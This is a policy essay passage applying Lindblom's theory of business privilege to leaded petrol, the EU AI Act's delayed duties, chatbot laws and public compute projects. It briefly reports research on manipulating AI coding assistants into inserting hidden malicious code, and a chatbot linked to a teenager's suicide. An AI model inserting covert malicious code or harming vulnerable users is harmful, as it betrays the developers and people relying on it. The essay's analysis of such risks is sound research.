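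Lindblom supplied much of this argument in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), twenty years after his first article on incrementalism. Critics had said that making policy in small steps leads to conservatism. He and Dahl replied in 1976 that small changes can add up, and in the 1979 article he added that the speed of change is the size of each step multiplied by how often steps are taken. For example, a government that cuts a pollution limit by 2 points every year lowers it by 20 points in ten years, which is more than a single cut of 15 points.

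Lindblom thought the real trouble in the United States was that even small steps came too rarely, because too many people held vetoes. Some of the vetoes belonged to parts of the government, and others were private. Property rights let a company refuse to change how it uses its plants and withhold information that officials need. As in the 1976 preface, he proposed reducing the number of vetoes.

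A veto protects whatever rule already exists, including one that companies hate, so it doesn't favour business by itself. Vetoes favour business mainly when an industry is new and has few rules, because blocking change then keeps it unregulated. They also favour business when companies can block attempts to tighten a rule but the people it protects can't block attempts to loosen it.

### How equal mistakes can produce drift

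Suppose that an industry's safety rules start at the right level. Each year, new technology and bad drafting produce two errors that each make the rules one step too strict and two that each make them one step too loose, so the errors cancel out. Companies notice the strict errors immediately and get both corrected within the year, but officials correct only one loose error every two years. Corrections therefore loosen the rules by two steps a year and tighten them by half a step, which leaves them 15 steps too loose after ten years.

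If officials eventually fix every error, policy stops drifting but can still settle in the wrong place. Suppose strict errors last six months, lax ones last four years, and two new errors of each kind occur each year. About one strict error and eight lax ones will then be awaiting correction at any time. If each error moves policy one step, policy will be about seven steps too lax.

Occasional large tightenings could prevent this drift. If rules were loosened by one step twice a year, a tightening of four steps every two years would exactly offset the loosening. The burst of American consumer and environmental laws that Vogel described may have been such a correction, so counting amendments without measuring their size is not enough to establish drift.

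Mistakes that favour business may be somewhat harder to correct even if companies have no special power, because a company knows what a rule costs it, while people harmed by a lax rule may not know that they have been harmed, or by what. But strict rules can also do hidden harm, since people rarely organise on behalf of a product that a rule kept off the market.

### Fifty years of leaded petrol

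Lead in petrol is a long-running and well-documented example of a lax rule. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to add a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too soon. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about this, its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, conceded that "no actual experimental data has been taken" but was confident that the average street would have no detectable lead (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

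In October 1924, five workers who made the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms. New York banned leaded petrol. The federal Bureau of Mines then published animal experiments that found no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, had the right to approve drafts. Other scientists objected that the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

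Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, gave a more accurate forecast. In a speech in April 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. The government held a hearing the next month. Production resumed after a brief pause, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, and use of leaded petrol did not peak until the 1970s and 1980s.

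For about four decades, almost all research on lead came from industry or from scientists it paid. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors had before the industrial revolution. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) adds that industry could restrict what its funded researchers published. This is the veto through information that Lindblom had in mind, and here it probably did more to delay correction than any threat to close a factory.

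Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first health rule as young employees of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which proposed it in February 1972. Industry witnesses said that as many as 50 refineries might not survive, and a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job. During the Arab oil embargo of 1973, senior executives told the two men that removing lead was politically impossible. But an environmental group had sued the agency, and in October the court gave it 30 days to decide. The agency issued the rule on 6 December 1973, aiming to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. One small, old refinery eventually closed, supposedly because of the lead rules.

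The companies challenged the rule up to the Supreme Court and lost, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. As late as the 1990s, the additive maker Octel ran newspaper advertisements in New Zealand headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer", and *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* reports that the energy minister began to waver over the phase-out in 1994. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop using it, 99 years after Clark's warning. It used up its stocks in July 2021, according to UNEP (2021), the United Nations' environment agency.

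Leaded petrol is a strong illustration of Lindblom's worry, but the case is complicated because business was divided by the 1970s. Car makers needed catalytic converters to meet other pollution limits, and lead ruins the converters, so a separate EPA rule required lead-free petrol for new cars. Lead might have stayed in petrol considerably longer if car makers had still wanted it.

It is also unclear when officials should have known better. The delay is 51 years counting from Clark's warning, but less than two years counting from the EPA's first proposal. Many public health scientists in the early 1970s sincerely thought that old paint was the main danger to children and that petrol was a distraction. Lead paint is itself awkward for a general theory of business privilege, because countries that all depended on private investment treated it differently. Much of Europe and Australia banned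 it between 1909 and the 1930s, mostly to protect painters, while the United States allowed it indoors until 1971.

The deaths in New Jersey led to a ban in New York almost immediately, but the harm to children, which no one could see without a blood test, continued for another half-century. So the visibility of a harm may affect how quickly it is corrected at least as much as who profits from it.

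### Europe postpones its AI rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is a recent example of a correction in the other direction. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the screening and lending software and in August 2027 for the safety components.

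Companies were supposed to have technical standards by then. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have complied. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

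Poland and the Czech Republic suggested delaying the AI Act's implementation in June 2025 (IAPP, *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). On 3 July, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, Siemens and the French model developer Mistral asked for a two-year delay (AFP, 2025, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*). They argued that a pause would send "innovators and investors around the world a strong signal" (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The executives were openly asking for an inducement in Lindblom's sense.

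American companies and their government wanted a delay as well. Vice President JD Vance had already attacked European regulation as excessive. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the companies' requests with the Commission's text. Meta wanted a pause in enforcement, and two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, wanted the duties to start no sooner than twelve months after the standards or other guidance appeared. The two campaign groups also report that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. The Commission's text closely resembles the requests, but Hacker and Pierson warn that companies can want something that officials would have done anyway.

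In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), academics and civil society groups opposed any delay. The Commission at first refused to delay the Act. But on 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, under which the high-risk duties would start once standards and other support were available, or at a final deadline if they were not.

Parliament and the member states replaced this arrangement with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

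The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law itself, gives the official reason for the delay, which is that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities would raise the cost of compliance too far to justify the original date. This is a respectable argument. Suppose a small company spends €200,000 making its recruitment software comply in 2026, and a standard published a year later forces it to redo half the work. The company would spend another €100,000 without giving job applicants any more protection. Small technology companies made a similar complaint about missing standards in the European Digital SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*.

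But companies also help write European standards, and the law was delayed because the standards were late. Records of who held up the drafting would show whether the delay was an honest mistake or something closer to a veto.

The companies did not get everything they asked for. CCIA and DigitalEurope had wanted a delay with no end date, but the delay in the final law has an end date. The executives had also wanted to pause the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the act that matters most to frontier AI companies, but those rules began in August 2025 as planned. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the new law for a broad pause.

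The postponement will still matter well beyond 2028, however, because the act exempts any system whose type and model is already on sale when the duties begin, unless its design changes significantly. The delay gives companies 16 more months to put systems on sale under that exemption. A recruitment program launched in November 2027, and new copies of it, could stay outside the rules for years.

### How quickly rules tightened after AI harmed people

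In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October, and the case became widely known. A California senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, in January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

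On the same day, Newsom vetoed a much stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose several other dangers. Technology trade groups had opposed it. Newsom said it might end up banning minors from using such chatbots altogether. After more families had sued, Character.AI voluntarily went further than SB 243 and stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

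Legislators also used the Digital Omnibus to tighten the rules quickly. The Commission's proposal had not included a ban on "nudifying" tools, which make fake sexual images of real people. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok caused an outcry by making such images of women and children. Legislators added a ban to the bill, which they were already considering, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

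| Correction | Direction | Evidence of the error | Final decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on lead in petrol | Tighter | Henderson's speech, April 1925 | December 1973 | Nearly 49 years |
| California's chatbot law | Tighter | Lawsuit over Setzer's death, October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months |
| EU ban on nudifying tools | Tighter | Grok images, January 2026 | July 2026 | 6 months |
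| EU delay to high-risk duties | Looser | First missed standards deadline, April 2025 | July 2026 | 15 months |

Among the three AI cases, the loosening took longest, which is the opposite of what the drift example assumes. But these are only three cases from two very different legislatures, and the starting dates are debatable. Counting from Setzer's death instead of the lawsuit would add eight months, and counting from the appearance of a notorious nudifying app in 2019 would mean the European ban took seven years. The steps also differ in size, and a reminder every three hours is a small one.

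Still, the cases offer little evidence that AI rules loosen quickly and tighten slowly. The harms to minors were easy to understand and had identifiable victims, so politicians had reasons to act, as Culpepper's work on public attention would suggest. A hiring program that wrongly rejects one good applicant in fifty is more like lead dust, because none of the people it rejects can tell what happened. The high-risk duties address harms of this kind, and the EU agreed to postpone them.

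The EU and California corrections also differed in timing, which the table does not show. The EU corrected the burden on companies before the duties applied, because companies knew the start date and could complain in advance. California acted after a child had died. Companies will often have this advantage, since legislatures publish new duties long before they take effect, while no one knows in advance when an accident will happen.

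Delay in correcting a mistake matters more when the mistake is hard to reverse. Lead from old exhausts is still in the soil of many cities. Barnett considers the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because people can copy its files and run them on a few chips. He adds that nobody knows how to recognise such a point of no return before passing it. Tightening the rules two years after a mistake like that may be too late to correct it.

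### Strict rules can outlive their purpose too

Companies often wait a long time for a rule they dislike to be relaxed. Since 2009 EU law has required websites to get consent before storing most cookies, the small files that track visitors. Many people now dismiss the resulting banners without reading them. Google, Microsoft, publishers and telecoms companies wanted the rule relaxed, but the Commission did not propose this until November 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote a court document in which Google said it had succeeded in slowing down a stricter privacy law. So some of the world's richest companies could help to block stricter rules, but for 16 years they could not get an existing one relaxed. The legislative process seems to protect existing rules, whichever side they favour.

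Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes a similar complaint about the AI Act. She thinks it demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus gained time without fixing this. The error she describes has survived a year of lobbying by large companies and pressure from Washington.

Some strict rules survive because businesses want them. The Jones Act of 1920 allows only American-built ships to carry goods between American ports. It raises shipping costs for other companies and their customers, but shipbuilders have defended it for a century. If the Act is a mistake, it is an overly strict rule that favours at least one industry. An established AI developer could defend a costly licensing rule for the same reason, as Stigler's theory predicts.

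A study that simply counted how often rules loosened would therefore miss some business victories and count some sensible repairs as favours.

### A fair test

Researchers would need to choose cases before looking at how they ended, because mistakes that took a long time to correct, such as leaded petrol, are better known than lax rules that officials fixed in a month. They could take every duty in, say, twenty safety laws and ask independent experts to identify the errors without telling them what happened next. The sample should also include warnings that proved wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards*, which covers the history of leaded petrol, also has a chapter on false alarms, including swine flu and food irradiation.

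For each error, the researchers would record:

- **Direction.** Was the rule too strict or too loose, and would correcting it help or hurt the industry as a whole, its established firms and the public?
- **Evidence.** When did officials first receive evidence of the error, how strong was it, and did it come from anyone without a stake in the outcome?
- **Time and size.** How long did a binding correction take, and how much of the error did it remove?

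A comparison of how quickly officials correct rules that are too strict and rules that are too lax would have to include errors that nobody has corrected yet. Suppose there are ten errors of each kind. Officials fix all ten strict rules in two years. They fix five of the lax rules in one year and never fix the other five. Someone who looks only at completed corrections will conclude that officials fix lax rules twice as fast, even though half of the lax rules are still in place.

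The date of the first evidence also needs to be chosen carefully, because an industry that controls research can delay that evidence. If the government's response to lead were timed only from when independent scientists published good data, the companies' control of research would make the response look faster. A safer method would be to record two dates, one for the first credible warning and one for strong independent evidence, and check whether the gap between them is longer when the industry pays for the research.

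If Lindblom is right, policy errors that favour an industry last longer than errors that hurt it, even when the evidence against them is equally strong, and the gap is widest where officials depend most on that industry's investment. A pluralist would expect the gap to shrink or disappear after accounting for publicity and how well the victims had organised. If both kinds of error lasted equally long, the problem would be too many vetoes in general, and reducing them would help companies stuck with bad rules as much as people the rules fail to protect.

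The AI Act will soon provide another case. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies will probably ask for more time. Researchers could record any evidence before then that unregulated hiring or credit systems have harmed people, and then check whether the EU gives that evidence as much weight as the missing standards.

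## Whether public compute and public AI would reduce dependence

Officials would have less reason to postpone or soften rules for AI companies if they could get the same services elsewhere. Governments could try to supply some of those services themselves through public compute and public AI. Public compute is computing capacity for AI that a public body owns, funds or allocates. Public AI means models or services that public bodies build and govern for public use. Public projects are far too small to replace the economic growth that comes from private data centres, but they could make governments less dependent on companies for running agencies and finding out what AI models can do.

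### Lindblom's remedies

In the last chapters of *Politics and Markets*, Lindblom suggested two ways to weaken the privilege of business, but he did not develop either into a programme.

One option Lindblom considered was to pay companies to accept control. Defence contractors accept close supervision in return for assured profits, and he thought a government could offer the same deal to firms that sell to ordinary customers. He thought this "financial indulgence" could offset "regulatory severity". Customers would still decide what firms sold, but officials could steer other decisions, for example towards saving energy.

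Lindblom's other suggestion was to keep markets but rely less on private corporations. Walzer's review in The New York Review of Books describes Lindblom's chapter on Yugoslavia, which was trying to combine markets with worker-controlled firms, as mostly sympathetic. Yugoslavia was only a partial model, because the central government still made the big economic decisions and was likely to jail anyone who campaigned for polyarchy. A state-owned cloud service that competed with Amazon would be a much smaller step in the same direction.

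McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, a critique published by the RAND Corporation, compared the first suggestion with the record of defence contracting. He agreed that contractors accept a good deal of control, but thought assured profits were only part of the reason, since many contractors had no other customers. A company that could sell elsewhere would want far more money to accept that control. In the early years of nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Commission offered firms assured profits to build experimental plants and asked for little control in return, yet only a few accepted, and without much enthusiasm.

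Lindblom's own account of executives also suggested that their autonomy would be expensive to buy. He had written that managers pursue profit as a kind of game, and McNaugher replied that they would no longer be playing it if officials made the decisions.

The government would also have to check what it was paying for. Each military service employed a large staff to follow contractors' costs and decisions. McNaugher called these staffs a "parallel hierarchy" to the companies' own management, and they were hard to control. In the early 1970s the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, told project offices to set strict cost limits and give up some performance to meet them. Several projects stayed close to their limits at first, but costs rose again as the weapons neared production and the services decided they wanted more performance.

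McNaugher concluded that under Lindblom's plan a "bureaucratic veto" would become the most damaging veto. He had good evidence that the Pentagon was hard to steer, but he did not compare the resulting harm with the harm from the business veto.

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 supports McNaugher's point about other customers, since the Pentagon was only one of many buyers of Claude. Guaranteed profits can also weaken a company's incentive to be efficient. Shareholders normally push for lower costs and new products because they keep what is left after everyone else is paid. *Private Profits and Public Business*, a 2025 law article, argues that this reasoning may not hold in industries where the government sets profits, reimburses costs or guarantees returns.

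Paying for control may deepen the government's dependence on companies. The Cato Institute's *Defense Monopoly* describes Cold War contractors as private arsenals that the government needed for its most advanced weapons, and argues that Congress later kept assembly lines open to preserve jobs.

### What a public alternative could supply

Public compute is closer to Lindblom's second suggestion, because the government supplies a service itself instead of paying a company to behave differently. It could help in four ways.

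Public AI could be a fallback if a company refused to serve the government. Suppose an agency pays a developer $10 million a year for a model, and losing the service would cost the agency $50 million a year in delays and extra staff. If the agency has no alternative, the developer can demand much more than $10 million, or threaten to leave over a new audit rule. If the agency could move to a public service within a month for $12 million a year, the developer would have little to gain from doing either, even if the agency never switched. But the fallback works only if staff test it regularly, because software that nobody has run for two years will probably fail when they need it.

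Running such a service would also teach officials how the technology works. McNaugher saw the Pentagon's parallel hierarchy mainly as a drawback, but it gave officials the information and expertise to question what contractors told them. AI regulators mostly lack both. Engineers who run models every day would be harder to mislead about how much a safety test costs or how long it takes.

A third use of public compute is independent testing. Evaluators who test a model through its developer's own service may reveal their tests to the developer, and running the model on public machines avoids this. The National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes several independent research projects that used public computing. In one, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette investigated whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while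 their output looked normal. Another lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Such work is easiest with models whose files anyone can download. For a closed model such as Claude, the developer would have to hand over the files, and public compute does not give officials the power to demand them.

Finally, a public AI service could be a benchmark for the price and quality of private ones. In *Planning Through the Market*, Domhoff suggests that government agencies could own companies that compete in markets dominated by a few large firms. He cites the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government created in the 1930s to produce electricity and fertiliser. Private utilities protested, but southern Democrats, who disliked the New York holding companies behind those utilities, supported the authority. A public AI service would at least show officials what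 it costs to answer a million questions. To force down other companies' prices, it would also need enough spare capacity for their customers to switch.

### What governments have built so far

The American, European, British and Swiss projects offer quite different things, and one of the two American projects does not exist yet.

| Project | Who runs it | Public money | Capacity | Suppliers and partners | Status |
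|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | NSF, with other agencies and universities | $35 million over five years, for operations only | About 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent in the pilot | 28 private contributors, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI | Moving from pilot to permanent programme |
| CalCompute, California | A state consortium, with the University of California as preferred host | None by May 2026 | None | Undecided | Design report due 1 January 2027 |
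| EU AI gigafactories | Public-private consortia | A planned €20 billion fund | About 100,000 chips each | Undecided when announced | Announced in February 2025; 76 expressions of interest by that June |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | University of Bristol | £225 million | 5,448 Nvidia chips | Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Fully running since July 2025 |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Public research budgets | Models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | Trained on Nvidia chips | Released in September 2025 |

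The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) shares out computing, data and models that mostly belong to others. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and has served about 900 research teams and educators, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (2026). In September 2026, supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas won a $35 million award to run it as a lasting service. They cannot spend the award on infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A bill to establish NAIRR in law passed the House Science Committee by 29 votes to 0 in June, with support from both parties. The NSF has also announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs.

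California created CalCompute in SB 53, its frontier AI law. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, calls for "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design it. But this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported that nobody had been appointed to the consortium because the legislature had not provided the money, although the consortium's report was due in little more than seven months.

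Californian colleges have started building their own AI computing facilities. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) describes a network of more than 20 campuses that together owned 1,044 AI chips in March. The colleges buy the machines, and specialists run them centrally. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some colleges are also designing alternatives to ChatGPT, though they continue to work with commercial providers.

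Britain has gone further with testing. When it announced Isambard-AI in 2023, it promised priority access to its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Apertus is the only one of the five projects that is a model. Its makers published the training data and methods along with the model, so anyone can inspect or run it without a company's permission.

### How much each purpose needs

The American operations award is $7 million a year. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on data centres in its 2025 financial year, or $7 million every 46 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the award pays for staff and coordination. The EU's supercomputing programme is a closer comparison because it buys machines. Its budget is €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to the coalition's comparison of public projects. Microsoft's plan for one year was about seventy times the programme's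 yearly average.

But governments don't need to match Microsoft for most of the uses described above. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of an installed rack of 72 AI chips at $4.5 million, which allows a rough estimate of the cost of each use. The estimate assumes that ten racks are enough to test finished models and that one rack can serve 5,000 officials.

| Purpose | Racks | Chips | Cost to install |
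|---|---|---|---|
| Testing finished models | 10 | 720 | $45 million |
| Fallback for 200,000 officials | 40 | 2,880 | $180 million |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 1,390 | 100,000 | About $6.25 billion |

If the racks last five years, testing and the fallback together cost $45 million a year, plus staff salaries and about $10 million in running costs. A large American state could afford this. Isambard-AI already has more chips than both uses require in this example, but they are an older type and researchers are using them.

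To train frontier models, a government would need a facility on the scale of a gigafactory and researchers whom private companies also want to hire, and it would have to produce a new model every few months to keep up. It could check developers' claims, or keep its benefits office running during a dispute, with a small fraction of those resources. Expertise may be harder to acquire than chips. A hundred engineers at $500,000 a year each would cost $50 million, nearly as much as the machines, and few public bodies can pay such salaries.

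### Would the dependence only move?

A critic could answer that public compute only replaces one set of suppliers with another. Nvidia made the chips in Isambard-AI and those that trained Apertus. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners of NAIRR, which is supposed to give researchers an alternative to such companies. In another public project, the Allen Institute for AI is developing open models for science with $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia.

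How much a public computing program depends on companies varies with the arrangement. A donor can stop giving. In July 2025 the cloud company Voltage Park offered NAIRR a million hours of computing (Brooks 2025, *Voltage Park Partners with US National Science Foundation for AI Research Resource*). If each hour means one chip running for an hour, the gift equals 114 chips running for a year. A cloud contractor can decline to renew a contract. But a chip maker has little power over machines it has already delivered, at least until they wear out. California's requirement that the state own and host CalCompute would therefore leave it less dependent than donations or cloud contracts would, even if every chip in it comes from Nvidia.

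Governments outside the United States also depend on Washington for access to advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales of these chips to many countries, including Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect. But the next generation of Apertus will need newer chips, and the Swiss government can't be sure that Washington will let it buy them.

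Public money may also end up subsidising the firms it was meant to replace. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that American states and towns stand to lose billions of dollars in tax revenue to the incentives that companies demand before they build data centres. The public gets no computing from these tax breaks, whereas a state could have bought about 22 racks with $100 million of the lost revenue. The European gigafactories fall between public ownership and subsidy, because private partners will own part of them. How much they reduce reliance on private firms will depend on how many hours public users can reserve, and whether they keep that right if a private partner pulls out.

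Public models are also likely to lag behind commercial ones. Apertus did well against other fully open models when it appeared, but it was far smaller than the best commercial models. A lag is often tolerable in a fallback. A benefits office may only need a model that sorts letters well, and it can download one instead of training its own. A lag matters much more to a cyber defence agency, which may face attackers with better models. For example, no public project could have given the National Security Agency a substitute for Mythos.

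### What officials might do with it

Public ownership has its own dangers. The UC CalCompute Coalition argues in an opinion article that Washington's break with Anthropic proved the need for public compute, since a state with its own machines would be less exposed to such disputes. But if the Pentagon had owned a model as capable as Claude, no company could have refused to let it use the model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some people would welcome that, but anyone who shares Anthropic's worries should want legal limits on how public AI is used.

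Researchers who depend on public compute also depend on the officials who fund it. Starting in April 2025, the NSF cancelled many grants after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, judged them too focused on diversity. Government Executive reports that the cancelled grants included work on detecting deepfakes. A private cloud company would probably have kept renting computers to these researchers as long as they could pay.

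These dangers are smaller when several bodies own the machines. The Californian campuses can keep running their machines if the state cancels its plans, and the state could keep running CalCompute if Washington closed NAIRR. Lindblom and Dahl defended independent organisations for this reason, and their argument also applies to independent public ones.

### Nationalising companies that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay, Schneier and Sanders go much further, proposing that the government take over the two companies if investors conclude that they are worthless. They doubt that either company can make a lasting profit, because frontier models are expensive to train, lose their lead within months and mostly behave alike, while competitors a few months behind give away open-weight models.

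One proposal would split each frontier AI company in two. Its research would go to a public body similar to a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Its computing would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. The public could then see how the models work, keep advertisers out and limit training to what seemed worth the cost. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers' pay would fall towards civil service levels.

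Waiting for an AI company to fail before taking it over has a practical advantage. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, nearly five times the roughly $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on research and development each year. The government could not buy it at that price out of a research budget. A takeover after a collapse would also provoke less automatic punishment, because investors would have little left to withdraw, as Block observed of depressions.

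But the reasons for expecting OpenAI to fail also weaken the case for nationalising it. If the models are nearly interchangeable and free ones are only months behind, a government could download a free one and run it on public machines. It might still want OpenAI's researchers, who are the hardest part of the company to replace, but it cannot nationalise them. Schneier and Sanders accept that employees who dislike the new pay can go elsewhere, and if private developers are still hiring, many of the best would leave. The government would then own OpenAI's old models but still depend on whichever company had hired the researchers.

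The takeover would help most if the whole industry collapsed at once, because the researchers would have fewer places to go and agencies would have no other supplier. It would also give control of the leading models to an administration that a court had just found to have punished a developer for its public criticism. Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight to prevent abuse. Congress would have to establish that oversight before the takeover, because a president who already controlled the models would have little reason to agree to it.

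### Public shares

A milder alternative is to give the public a financial stake in successful AI companies. Schneier and Sanders mention proposals for the federal government to take some of the companies' stock for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) or to pay taxpayers a dividend from the companies' revenues. But either could make officials more reluctant to regulate the companies.

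If the government owned 10 per cent of a company worth $965 billion, its stake would be worth $96.5 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by 5 per cent would cost the public fund holding that stake $4.8 billion on paper. If the fund paid yearly dividends to voters, voters would also have a reason to oppose the rule. A tax on profits creates a similar but less immediate conflict, because tax revenue does not fall the day a minister announces a bill.

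Shares give the government control only if they carry the right votes. When the United States took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had accepted a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which carries no claim on profits but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could give officials a say over the release of a dangerous model, for example. It would not let them order the company to build anything, so the government would still have to offer the company inducements to invest.

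### Signs that dependence had fallen

Enforcing a costly rule after an important supplier had threatened to withdraw would be better evidence of a government's independence than the number of chips it owns, which is a poor measure. The evidence would be stronger if the supplier did withdraw and the agencies kept working, because officials might otherwise have enforced the rule only because they thought the supplier was bluffing.

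Even then, the public service might not be the cause. The agencies could have switched to another private company, as the Pentagon did when OpenAI was willing to sell. A better test would compare two states that proposed the same rule and faced the same threat, when only one had a working public service.

Contract terms provide another test, which doesn't require a dispute. If a developer lowers its price or accepts stricter audits when a public alternative becomes available, but doesn't do so for similar governments without one, the alternative is probably working. If officials have a tested fallback and still drop a rule because they fear losing data centres or tax revenue, they depend on the companies' investment, and more public computing on this scale would not reduce that dependence.
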